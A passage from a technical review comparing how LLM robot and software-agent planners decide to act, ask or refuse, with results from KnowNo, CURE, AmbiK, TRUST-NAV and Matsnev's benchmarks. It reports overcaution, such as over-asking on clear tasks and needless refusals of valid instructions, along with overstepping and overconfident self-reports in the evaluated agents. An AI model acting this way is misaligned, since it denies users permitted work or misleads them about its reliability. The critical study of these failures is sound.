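Tests of KnowNo in *Introspective Planning*, using 200 clear instructions and 200 ambiguous ones, support the same conclusion. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked about 67% of the clear instructions and 86.5% of the ambiguous ones. With GPT-4, it asked about 36.5% and 85.5%. Switching to GPT-4 almost halved the rate of questions about clear instructions but barely changed the rate for ambiguous ones. Many of GPT-3.5's questions therefore came from the model's weakness, but nothing in an individual list would have shown which ones.

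A list may also be long because several options are acceptable. If the user wants any soda, Coke and Sprite are both acceptable, so the robot doesn't need clarification. Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee to such tasks by requiring the list to contain at least one acceptable option, but the robot still asks whenever the list has more than one option.

Because all tasks share one threshold, a knowledge gap on one task can also make the robot ask about another. In the ten-task example, suppose a larger knowledge gap on task 9 had lowered the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.05. The ninth smallest score would then be 0.90, and the threshold would fall to 0.10. The robot would ask about a clear request whose options had probabilities of 0.85 and 0.12, although the planner's knowledge of that task hadn't changed.

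### Explanations from similar tasks

Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac developed introspective planning to match the planner's uncertainty to the ambiguity of the task. They gave a language model 400 tasks with the valid options already marked and had it explain why those options were valid. For a new instruction, the planner retrieves the explanations for the three most similar instructions and uses them as examples for its own reasoning. It then either lists the options it predicts are valid, a method called direct prediction, or applies a conformal threshold, as KnowNo does.

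They also introduced more informative measures than the success and help rates. Over-asking is the share of clear tasks on which the robot asks. Overstepping is the share of wrong actions among those it takes without asking. An exact list contains all the valid options and no others. The table gives results with GPT-4 on 200 household tasks that included safety hazards, with a target of 85% for the conformal methods. Success means the list contained the option the user wanted.

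| Method | Success | Asked | Over-asking | Overstepping | Exact lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Direct prediction, no explanations | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

Adding explanations to the conformal method cut over-asking from 51.3% to 6.4%. The explanations raise the probability of the right option on the calibration tasks, which raises the threshold and shortens the lists. But asking GPT-4 to list the valid options without explanations brought over-asking down to 3.8%, so much of KnowNo's over-asking seems to come from the way it uses letter probabilities and sets a threshold on them. The explanations helped more clearly in direct prediction, where they cut overstepping from 36.2% to 3.8%. However,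 direct prediction doesn't guarantee a success rate, and it has no setting that a designer could adjust to reach a chosen one.

Some of the improvement comes from added knowledge, since the explanations can supply safety facts that the planner lacks. In a separate test on safety-critical tasks, such as choosing between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave, KnowNo's lists included an unsafe option 64% of the time. The figure was 6% with explanations and direct prediction.

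The direct version with GPT-4 asked about 1% of the clear instructions and 90.5% of the ambiguous ones. A single decision to ask or act can therefore follow ambiguity closely when the planner has the relevant knowledge. When it doesn't, the robot still can't tell why it is uncertain. *Introspective Planning* acknowledges that the method can't distinguish types of uncertainty and warns that this could make it unsafe in safety-critical systems.

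These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier. Later work has kept the conformal threshold and tried to improve the planner. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner so that conformal lists become shorter, and reports fewer requests for help than its baselines. Shorter lists are an improvement if the planner has learned which option is right, but if it has only learned which cup most users want, the robot no longer gives users who want the other one a chance to say so.

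### Preference, common sense and safety in AmbiK

The kitchen scenes in these experiments were simple, with about three objects on the counter. Scenes in AmbiK, the dataset of paired kitchen instructions by Ivanova and colleagues, average about 23 objects, and a plan takes about seven actions. Mistral, a language model, wrote the clear instructions and ChatGPT made each one ambiguous with small changes, for example by turning "the glass food storage container" into "the food storage container". Three people then checked the results. The 1,000 pairs fall into three classes:

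| Class | Share | What the robot must settle | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 42% | whether to put honey in a glass or plastic container | always ask |
| Common-sense knowledge | 42.5% | which kitchen item to use for toasting bread | rarely ask |
| Safety | 15.5% | which plate can go in the microwave | rarely ask |

The annotation guide counts an instruction as ambiguous if a person would ask about it, or if a robot without ordinary human knowledge might be unsure. Tasks in the common-sense class meet only the second condition. For example, a person told to toast some bread uses the toaster. If a robot asks what to use, the user's answer would give the robot a fact about kitchens but no new information about what the user wants. The robot has a knowledge gap, but a study that only counts questions would record it as having noticed an ambiguous instruction.

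The line between preference and common sense depends on custom. Ivanova and colleagues expect a robot to wash vegetables for a salad without asking, and expect anyone who prefers them unwashed to say so. They treat safety separately because mistakes there are more serious, so asking an obvious question is more acceptable.

They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 800 AmbiK tasks after calibrating on 100, with a target of 80%. LAP multiplies each option's probability by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe. LofreeCP uses repeated samples instead of token probabilities. A fourth method, Binary, has the model write one action and label it "certain" or "uncertain". The table shows how often the robot asked in a selection of the tests:

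| Method | Model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo | Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP | Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LofreeCP with GPT-4 asked most often about common-sense tasks, where a person would not ask, and least often about preferences, where the robot should always ask. With GPT-3.5, it also asked most often about common-sense tasks (40%) and least often about preferences (24%).

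A robot planner that never asks questions can appear to have good judgement. KnowNo with GPT-4 scored 100% for its decisions about whether to ask on common-sense tasks, because the right decision on those tasks is not to ask. Yet its lists of options contained only 7% of the keywords that identify the intended actions. The robot didn't ask because GPT-4 put almost all its probability on one option, often a wrong one. Calibration lowered the threshold for including an option almost to zero, but the other options still fell below it.

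The prompt that Ivanova and colleagues print offers only options A to D, so this isn't quite a test of KnowNo as Ren and colleagues designed it. Without option E, the list can't cover an action the planner left out, and the original guarantee doesn't carry over. Ivanova and colleagues' version did much better on KnowNo's own kitchen tasks, with a success rate of 79%.

Some of AmbiK's published figures also conflict. KnowNo with GPT-4 never asks, so its lists must never have more than one option, but another table reports a longer list for the ambiguous instruction in 16% of pairs. A baseline that never asks includes none of the intended keywords in its actions, while Binary, which uses the same prompt to write its action, includes 69% of them on clear tasks. The comparison of asking rates is more consistent. With every method and model, the robot asked about preference tasks at most two percentage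 points more often than about clear ones.

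## Robot planners that score the sources separately

If a robot knows why it is unsure, it can ask the user about an unclear request and refuse an impossible one. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) presents an early planner of this kind, which sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. The right class depends on the robot. If someone says "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine, a cooking robot should make coffee, a cleaning robot can't help, and a massage robot may need to ask for more details.

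CLARA first measures how much the planner's answer varies with its prompt. The planner answers the same command 15 times, each time with a different selection of worked examples and a different order of the objects in the scene. CLARA turns the objects named in the answers into vectors and averages the distances between them. If the command is "pick a block" and the table has red, yellow and blue blocks, the planner picks different blocks and the average distance is large. Park and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of this average for clear commands, so about one clear command in five exceeds it. When a command exceeds the threshold, CLARA asks the language model whether a robot with these skills can do the task. If the model answers yes, CLARA classifies the command as ambiguous and the robot asks the user a question; otherwise, CLARA classifies it as infeasible.

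The test set for CLARA had about 5,200 commands, most of them written by a language model and checked by people. With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, CLARA separated clear commands from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.867 for entropy divided by the length of the answer. CLARA put 71% of commands in the right class, compared with 53% when InstructGPT chose among the three classes directly. CLARA's advantage was therefore in telling the three classes apart, since it detected unclear commands only about as well as the simple entropy score did.

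Some of CLARA's mistakes came from single words. It classified "Clean the kitchen after cooking a meal with bacon and banana" as feasible for a cooking robot, apparently because the command mentions cooking. CLARA also has no class for missing facts. Park and colleagues report that when a robot has to find an object it hasn't seen yet, CLARA treats the uncertainty as an ambiguous command and asks the user, although the robot should probably look around first.

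### How CURE computes its score

After the planner has written a plan, CURE, the method of Yin and colleagues, estimates three quantities and combines them into one score. A small open Llama model processes the instruction, the scene description and the plan, and CURE uses its last-layer hidden state at the final token as the task encoding. Yin and colleagues keep the Llama model fixed and train only small networks that take the encoding as input. CURE needs only the text of the plan from the planner, so the planner can be a closed model.

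The first quantity is familiarity, which CURE measures by random network distillation. This technique comes from reinforcement learning, where it rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. One network, the target, has random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the encodings of known tasks. The predictor does this well for tasks like those in its training data and badly for others, so its error indicates how new a task is:

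$$A_{\text{sim}}=\lVert \mathbf{z}_{\text{target}}-\mathbf{z}_{\text{pred}}\rVert_2 .$$

A larger value means the task is less similar to the known ones, despite the subscript. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that it had been unclear what kind of uncertainty this error measures. They relate it to disagreement among several networks and to Bayesian inference.

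In CURE, the error measures distance from a particular set of robot training tasks, so it is only a rough guide to the planner's knowledge. A planner may be able to plan how to put a mango in a drawer even if that set includes no mangoes. The encoding also contains the wording of the instruction, so an odd phrasing of an ordinary request could raise the error.

Another network uses the same encoding to estimate an ambiguity score *A*ₐₘᵦ and a success probability *p*, both between 0 and 1. Each training example records whether the instruction was ambiguous and whether the planned action succeeded. On ambiguous examples, training adjusts only the ambiguity output, so *p* estimates the chance of success when the instruction is clear.

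Yin and colleagues call the uncertainty in *p* intrinsic and attribute it to the environment. But a plan can also fail because the planner didn't know that a bowl was metal, and the training examples don't distinguish that failure from a slipped grip. Much of the planner's missing knowledge may therefore affect *p* instead of the familiarity score.

They also offer a slower check for ambiguity, in which a language model lists every object and destination that fits the instruction. The ambiguity score is 1 if the model lists more than one of either, and 0 otherwise.

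CURE combines the three quantities as

$$U=1-\alpha_1(1-\alpha_2A_{\text{amb}})\,p+\alpha_3A_{\text{sim}},$$

with weights α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.6 and α₃ = 30. Here are four invented tasks:

| Task | Ambiguity | *p* | *A*ₛᵢₘ | Calculation | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 1 − 0.90 + 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Ambiguous and easy | 1 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.06 | 0.70 |
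| Clear and hard | 0 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 1 − 0.36 + 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous, easy and unfamiliar | 1 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.60 | 1.24 |

The last task has a score above 1, so *U* isn't a probability. The familiarity error has no upper limit, and its size depends on details of the two networks, so the weight of 30 has no meaning outside this system.

Without the familiarity term, *U* is 1 minus the product of the chance of choosing the right reading and the chance of carrying it out, as in the earlier calculation for an ambiguous request. With α₂ = 0.6, the chance of choosing the right reading is 40% for every instruction with an ambiguity score of 1, whether there are two cups on the counter or five. Ambiguity also adds less to *U* for hard tasks, 0.12 when *p* is 0.2 compared with 0.54 when *p* is 0.9, because a misreading changes the outcome less often when the task would probably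 fail anyway.

The second and third tasks have the same *U*, although asking the user a question would help only with the ambiguous one. But CURE computes the ambiguity score separately, so a robot could use it to decide whether to ask. Yin and colleagues describe proceeding, halting and asking for clarification as possible responses, but their experiments test only how *U* ranks the tasks.

### The kitchen and tabletop results

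To measure that order, Yin and colleagues introduced a help-rate score. A person takes over the tasks with the highest *U* first and always succeeds, while the robot does the rest alone. The success rate therefore rises as the person takes over more tasks, and it rises faster if the tasks with high *U* are the ones that would have failed. The score compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

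$$\text{help-rate score}=\frac{\text{actual area}-\text{random area}}{\text{perfect area}-\text{random area}} .$$

In the earlier ten-task example, the robot succeeds at six tasks on its own. Suppose a person takes over the five tasks with a graded score of 0.40. Three of them would have failed, so the success rate rises from 60% to 90%, then to 100% when the person takes over all ten. The area under this curve is 0.85, compared with 0.80 for a random order and 0.92 for a perfect one. The help-rate score is therefore 0.05/0.12 = 0.42.

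If every task either succeeds or fails, the help-rate score equals 2 × ROC-AUC − 1. The graded score's ROC-AUC of 0.71 gives the same 0.42. The help-rate score therefore measures only ranking, not calibration.

Both experiments use tasks from Ren and colleagues. Some kitchen instructions contain an unclear pronoun. In one, the user mentions an apple and a bottle of water, says "it is rotten", and asks the robot to dispose of it. Common sense is enough to tell that "it" means the apple, since water doesn't rot. On the simulated tabletop, a robot arm moves three blocks and three bowls. The user may call a bowl a "receptacle", ask for "a few blocks", or say "next to" when they want a particular side.

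| Method | Kitchen: Spearman | Kitchen: help-rate score | Tabletop: Spearman | Tabletop: help-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective planning | 0.030 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.293 |
| KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| Ambiguity check alone | 0.433 | 0.371 | – | – |
| KnowNo with ambiguity check | 0.426 | 0.501 | – | – |
| CURE without familiarity | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
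| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.732 |
| CURE with ambiguity check | 0.466 | 0.547 | – | – |

Expressed as ROC-AUC, CURE's help-rate scores are 0.77 in the kitchen and 0.87 on the tabletop, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 for KnowNo. Yin and colleagues also tried other ways of prompting the planner for its confidence, such as having it reason first or rate each step, but none beat KnowNo's help-rate score in either experiment.

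The Spearman correlations add little evidence beyond the help-rate scores. When outcomes are pass-or-fail and few scores are tied, the Spearman correlation is the help-rate score multiplied by a constant that depends on the overall success rate. For KnowNo and every version of CURE, the ratio between the two is 0.85 to 0.87.

### What each part of CURE contributes

Familiarity contributes least, raising the help-rate score by 0.051 in the kitchen and 0.029 on the tabletop, or about 0.03 and 0.01 in ROC-AUC. Adding the slower ambiguity check to the complete method raises the kitchen score by another 0.013. Judging from the reported p-values, each experiment had about 300 tasks, which gives a single help-rate score a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing methods on the same tasks is more precise than that, and familiarity helps in both experiments, but the smallest of these gains could easily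 be due to chance.

The contribution of ambiguity is harder to measure because the variants overlap. In the paper's main text, the ambiguity check alone is a yes-or-no answer, but an appendix gives a formula for it that also includes expected success and familiarity. The results fit the yes-or-no version better, since the check's Spearman correlation is larger than its help-rate score, which can't happen with pass-or-fail outcomes unless many tasks have tied scores. If the check is a yes-or-no answer, one question about ambiguity ranks the kitchen tasks about as well as KnowNo does, with a ROC-AUC of 0.69 against 0.70. Ambiguity is evidently a common cause of failure in these tasks, as expected, since Ren and colleagues built many of them to be ambiguous.

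Combining the ambiguity check with KnowNo raises the kitchen score from 0.395 to 0.501, which looks like a clean test of adding ambiguity to an existing confidence score. But the formula is

$$U=1-(1-0.5A_{\text{amb}})\,p\,C_{\text{KnowNo}},$$

where *C* is KnowNo's confidence. It includes the trained network's estimate of success, so part of the gain may come from *p*.

The largest difference, 0.088 in the kitchen and 0.352 on the tabletop, is between KnowNo and CURE without familiarity. That version of CURE uses both outputs of the trained network, and Yin and colleagues don't test either output alone. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from ambiguity and how much from expected success.

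They also don't show that separate outputs are necessary. A fair comparison would train one network on the same encodings to predict failure directly, with ambiguous tasks included. If that network ranked the tasks as well as CURE did, the improvement would come from training on past results. This is plausible because a single score can also fall when a request is ambiguous.

### Whether the comparison is fair

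Yin and colleagues claim that their estimates match actual outcomes more closely than those of existing methods. The results support this for ranking in these two settings. However, CURE learned from examples labelled as successes or failures, while the competing scores came from language models that had no such training.

Training may help particularly on the tabletop, where a few phrases produce most of the ambiguity. A network trained on enough examples could learn that "a few blocks" and "next to" often lead to failure, which is useful if the robot will be given the same phrases again. Learning these phrases doesn't show that the network could recognize a new kind of ambiguous request, such as "the cup" when there are two cups.

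Yin and colleagues also chose the weights in the kitchen setting. They tried values of α₂ from 0.1 to 0.9 and of α₃ from 0 to 3,000, and kept the ones that gave the best results. They don't mention using separate tasks for this search, so the kitchen results may overstate CURE's performance. The tabletop experiment used the same weights, so it is a better test of them, and CURE's lead over KnowNo was larger there.

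Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated *U* to success rates. A designer could use past failure rates to relabel both *U* and KnowNo's confidence, then compare the two Brier scores. Without such a comparison, CURE provides no evidence that separate estimates improve calibration.

Any calibration would probably need repeating in a new home. Yin and colleagues report that CURE's uncertainty stays high in environments it hasn't seen, and that it needs new training to become accurate there. Suppose every task in an unfamiliar kitchen has a familiarity error of 0.04. The last term of the formula then adds 1.2 to every score, more than the other terms can add together. A robot that hands over tasks above a fixed value of *U* will hand over nearly all of them, including the ones the planner can do. This is cautious, but it doesn't distinguish a new kitchen from a dangerous task.

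### Separate risks before planning

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, keep the scores separate until the robot decides what to do. Before any planning, a language model reads the user's instruction and a summary of the robot's map. It writes three scores between 0 and 1, one for each possible fault in the instruction:

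- Ambiguity is high if several objects fit, as with "Go to the chair" in an apartment with many chairs.
- The missing-object score is high if the instruction mentions something that isn't on the map, such as a piano.
- The contradiction score is high if the objects and rooms exist but not in that combination, such as a refrigerator in the bedroom.

A weighted average of the three gives a merged risk:

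$$R=0.3\,s_{\text{ambiguity}}+0.4\,s_{\text{missing}}+0.3\,s_{\text{contradiction}} .$$

The robot first checks the separate scores. It refuses if the missing-object score is above 0.80 or the contradiction score is above 0.85, and it asks for clarification if the ambiguity score is above 0.40. If none of these rules applies, it uses the merged risk. It acts if the merged risk is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if it is above 0.30 but at most 0.70, and refuses if it is above 0.70.

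Sobczak and colleagues give an example to explain why they check the separate scores first. An instruction with a missing-object score of 0.9 and scores of 0 for the other faults has a merged risk of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A robot that used only the merged risk would ask for clarification, although the object it has been sent to almost certainly doesn't exist. With the separate check, the robot refuses because the missing-object score is above the limit of 0.80. The merged risk works even less well for ambiguity. An instruction with the maximum ambiguity score and no other fault has a merged risk of 0.30, so the robot would choose a chair and go to it without asking.

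Averaging lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.36, but other ways of merging the scores avoid this drop. If the scores were probabilities of independent faults, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − (1 − 0.9) × 1 × 1 = 0.9. But the robot would get the same 0.9 from an ambiguous instruction, so it still couldn't use the number to decide whether to refuse or ask.

With the published settings, the separate scores decide every refusal, and the merged risk can only turn an action into a question. An instruction that passes all the separate checks has a merged risk of at most 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.695, just below the 0.70 limit for refusal.

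### Results on TRUST-NAV

Sobczak and colleagues tested the framework on TRUST-NAV, their set of 206 navigation instructions for a simulated apartment. About half are valid, and the rest contain one of the three faults. Every language-model method used GPT-5.4-mini. The plain planner gets a list of objects without their positions. The planner with tools can search the full map and calculate distances. The framework with separate scores uses the same tools once it has decided to act. Each row of the table gives the share of correct decisions to act, ask or refuse, except the last, which gives the share of correct plans.

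| Instructions | Number | Plain planner | Planner with tools | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One destination | 34 | 97.06% | 100% | 91.18% |
| Several destinations | 61 | 93.44% | 78.69% | 72.13% |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 78.05% | 58.54% | 87.80% |
| Missing object | 40 | 67.50% | 92.50% | 82.50% |
| Contradiction | 30 | 86.67% | 86.67% | 96.67% |
| All decisions | 206 | 84.95% | 82.04% | 83.98% |
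| Correct plans, several destinations | 61 | 80.33% | 65.57% | 42.62% |

The framework was best at detecting ambiguity and contradictions. It recognized 36 of the 41 ambiguous instructions, compared with 32 for the plain planner and 24 for the planner with tools. Its lead of four over the plain planner could be chance. Its lead of 12 over the planner with tools is more convincing, and Sobczak and colleagues consider that planner the most direct comparison because it has the same model and map access. But the plain planner, which has no separate scores, also beat the planner with tools by eight instructions. Access to distances may have led the planner with tools to choose the nearest chair when it should have asked which one the user meant.

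The planner with tools was best at detecting missing objects, with 37 of 40 correct against 33 for the framework. Sobczak and colleagues suggest that looking an object up on the map is often enough. That result fits the view that a lookup is the right response to a missing fact. For example, the planner can check the map to see whether the apartment has a piano, so estimating the risk adds little.

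Across all instructions, the framework made 173 correct decisions and the plain planner made 175. Needless questions and refusals on valid instructions offset the framework's gains on faulty ones. The framework declined to act on 17 of the 61 valid instructions with several destinations, while the plain planner declined four. Which is better depends on how often users give faulty instructions. Slightly more than half of the instructions in TRUST-NAV are faulty, and in a home where nearly every instruction is valid, the plain planner would have a larger lead.

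Sobczak and colleagues attribute the framework's low rate of correct plans to its caution, but caution explains only part of it. The framework acted on 44 instructions with several destinations and planned 26 correctly and 18 incorrectly. The planner with tools acted on 48 and planned eight incorrectly. A check that runs before planning can block a good plan, but it shouldn't make the remaining plans worse. The two systems may differ in their planning prompts or something else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the risk scores.

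The study measures choices between responses and has no calibration results. Sobczak and colleagues selected the weights on a small validation set, but they didn't test whether an ambiguity score of 0.4 corresponds to any particular chance of error. They tested only one apartment. All three scores describe faults in the instruction, so none measures whether the robot can carry out a valid one.

### When the robot lacks the skill

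In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) also consider the robot's own abilities when deciding what it should do. Suppose a user asks a robot arm to insert a block into a hole. The robot may not know whether the user wants the left or the right hole, or its movements may not be precise enough for either. The robot can resolve the first problem by asking the user, but it needs more training to resolve the second.

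Their system samples several possible movements from the robot's control software and uses a learned model of the environment to predict the result of each. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes the predicted results in words and gives a probability to each description and to the option "none of the above". As in KnowNo, a conformal threshold determines which options go on a list. The robot acts if the list contains a single movement and asks the user if it contains several options. If the list contains only "none of the above", a person guides the robot through the task, and the system uses the corrections to improve the control software.

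The system therefore uses one threshold but gets information about the source of uncertainty from what is on the list. Yuan and colleagues drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whichever action it chooses by having the model judge the predicted results of movements the robot can make.

They also calibrate the threshold so that the list includes every suitable movement, whereas KnowNo's extension for several right answers requires at least one. The stricter rule makes the robot less likely to guess between two holes that both fit the instruction, but the robot will also ask unnecessary questions when the user would be happy with either.

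A mixed list, such as one movement and "none of the above", is harder to interpret. In this example, the robot is unsure whether it has the skill, but the stated rule makes it ask the user what they want because the list has more than one option. If the user repeats that the block goes in the left hole, that doesn't make the movement any more precise.

Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier systems that chose among movements without calibration. Their system adds both calibration and a choice between asking and retraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the two sources of uncertainty.

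## Benchmarks of web, household and tool-using agents

Software agents have the same two gaps as robots, and a designer can simply tell the agent to estimate each one. Matsnev tried this with agents that shop online, do household tasks in a text simulation and use websites. At each step, the agent writes two numbers between 0 and 1:

- Request uncertainty, *u*, is its estimate of how much the user has left open. It should be 0 if the instruction settles every detail, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing.
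- Action confidence, *c*, is its estimate that the next action will bring the task closer to completion, given how it currently understands the instruction.

If *u* reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. The agent writes *u* before choosing an action, so the estimate can affect the choice. One model call produces both numbers and a short explanation of each.

In the two-cups example, "the cup" should produce a high *u*, and the blue cup with the metallic rim should produce a low *u* and a low *c*. Matsnev's rule covers only the first case and specifies no action for a low *c*, so these experiments test whether an agent asks at the right time, but not whether it looks up a missing fact or hands over a task that is too hard for it.

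### Half the tasks with details removed

Matsnev modified two existing benchmarks so that half the tasks were underspecified. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the underspecified requests omit details such as colour and material but keep the product type and price limit. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the underspecified instructions omit either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks about an underspecified task, it receives the original instruction and continues.

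Both baselines use a single confidence score. In ReAct+UE, the agent alternates between reasoning and acting and writes its confidence at each step, but the score doesn't stay in the record the agent reads later. Uncertainty-aware memory (UAM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026, keeps the score and its explanation in the record. Matsnev's method adds *u* to UAM. Agents in all three conditions could ask for clarification.

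Matsnev scored the decision to ask with F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned underspecified tasks, recall is the share of underspecified tasks on which it asked, and

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

The table gives F1 for five models, with 100 tasks planned for each method on each benchmark.

| Model | WebShop: ReAct+UE | WebShop: UAM | WebShop: *u* and *c* | ALFWorld: ReAct+UE | ALFWorld: UAM | ALFWorld: *u* and *c* |
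|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.538 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.116 | 0.176 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.722 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.355 | 0.756 | 0.087 | 0.383 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.074 | 0.168 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.165 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.722 |
| Mean | 0.177 | 0.212 | 0.455 | 0.391 | 0.499 | 0.678 |

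On ALFWorld, the mean is 73% higher than with ReAct+UE and 36% higher than with UAM. On WebShop, it is more than twice as high as with either. But GPT-5.1 hardly improved on WebShop, and on ALFWorld DeepSeek did slightly worse than with either baseline.

### An agent that always asks

An agent that asks about every task would get an F1 of 0.667, which makes these scores look less impressive. With 50 underspecified tasks and 50 clear ones, half of its questions would be justified, so its precision would be 0.5. It would miss no underspecified task, so its recall would be 1, and its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5 = 0.667. On WebShop, only GLM-4.7 scored higher, and the mean of 0.455 is far lower. On ALFWorld, the mean of 0.678 is about equal to this baseline.

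F1 also rises when an agent simply asks more often. An agent that asks about a random 20% of tasks has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.29. Asking about a random 70% doubles F1 to 0.58. With GPT-OSS on ALFWorld, recall rose from 0.20 under ReAct+UE to 0.73 under Matsnev's method, so part of the gain in F1 would have appeared even if the extra questions had been random.

It is more informative to compare how often the agents asked about each kind of task. Matsnev doesn't list these rates, but the published precision, recall and accuracy determine them:

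| Model, with *u* and *c* | WebShop: underspecified | WebShop: clear | ALFWorld: underspecified | ALFWorld: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 26% | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70% | 58% | 93% | 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 51% | 51% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 84% | 73% | 30% |

On ALFWorld, every model asked for clarification more often on the underspecified tasks, so *u* carries information about the instruction there. On WebShop, only DeepSeek and GLM-4.7 did. GPT-OSS asked for clarification on 84% of the clear requests and 26% of the underspecified ones, so reversing its decisions would have raised its accuracy from 21% to 79%. One possible explanation is that the agent can ask at any point in a run. A detailed request gives it more chances to find that no product matches, and it may then ask the user about the request when the actual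 problem is a failed search.

The same arithmetic shows that Matsnev scored fewer runs than planned. For GPT-5.1, the percentages fit 81 runs on WebShop and 70 on ALFWorld. Of those 70 ALFWorld tasks, 31 were underspecified, so an agent that always asks would have had an F1 of 0.614 across the 70, close to GPT-5.1's 0.638. Most users would still prefer GPT-5.1, because it asked about only one of the 39 clear tasks, and an agent that always asks would have interrupted them on all 39.

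### Did the second number help, or the instructions?

All three versions on these two benchmarks tell the agent to ask for clarification if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details. Matsnev's version also tells the agent to be meticulous, to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, and to treat an arbitrary choice among equally plausible options as a sign that *u* should be high. It requires the agent to ask a question whenever *u* reaches the threshold.

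The extra instructions could make an agent ask more questions even if it wrote only one number. To isolate the effect of the split, Matsnev would have needed a baseline that had the same instructions and required the agent to ask when its confidence fell below a threshold, or a version with both numbers but without the extra instructions. Without either comparison, the results support the prompt as a whole but not the separation in particular.

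Matsnev tested thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which gave mean F1 scores of 0.464, 0.455 and 0.291 on WebShop and 0.71, 0.68 and 0.50 on ALFWorld. The models use the scale very differently. At 0.75 on ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the underspecified tasks, while DeepSeek's F1 rose to 0.878, above both of its baselines. A designer with some labelled tasks could therefore set a better threshold for each model, although Matsnev chose this method partly because it needs no labelled data.

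The additional questions didn't lead to more completed tasks. Mean success on the modified WebShop was 10.0% with ReAct+UE and 10.3% with *u* and *c*. On the modified ALFWorld, mean success fell from 41.2% to 37.3%, mostly because DeepSeek's success rate dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%. DeepSeek asked questions in 39% of clear tasks with ReAct+UE and 66% with *u* and *c*.

Across all the benchmarks, including the original versions of WebShop and ALFWorld and a set of simulated websites called REAL, mean success was 28.6% with ReAct+UE, 27.8% with UAM and 27.0% with *u* and *c*. Matsnev calls this decline capability dilution. In runs that failed only with *u* and *c*, the agent often reasoned back and forth at length about whether the request was complete, then reasoned little about the action. GPT-5.1's success on REAL fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, which fits that explanation, but GLM-4.7's rose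 from 0% to 13.0%. With at most 2,500 runs per method, a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the mean could easily be due to chance.

### Overconfidence and failure ranking

Separating the two numbers didn't fix calibration. Matsnev compared the action confidence at the last step of each run with whether the run succeeded. For GPT-5.1, all three methods were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. The other four models were also overconfident throughout.

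Some overconfidence follows from the definition of *c*, which assumes the agent has read the instruction correctly. In the earlier example of a request with two readings, leaving out the chance of a misreading lowered the stated risk from 46% to 10%. An agent would have to combine *u* with *c* to correct this, and Matsnev never combines them. The agents were also overconfident on the original benchmarks, which had no details removed, so misreadings can't be the whole cause. With GPT-5.1 and ReAct+UE on WebShop, the ECE was 0.48 on the original tasks and 0.64 on the modified ones.

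The last confidence score was better at ranking runs. This is the mean ROC-AUC over the five models on the original benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ReAct+UE | UAM | *u* and *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ALFWorld | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

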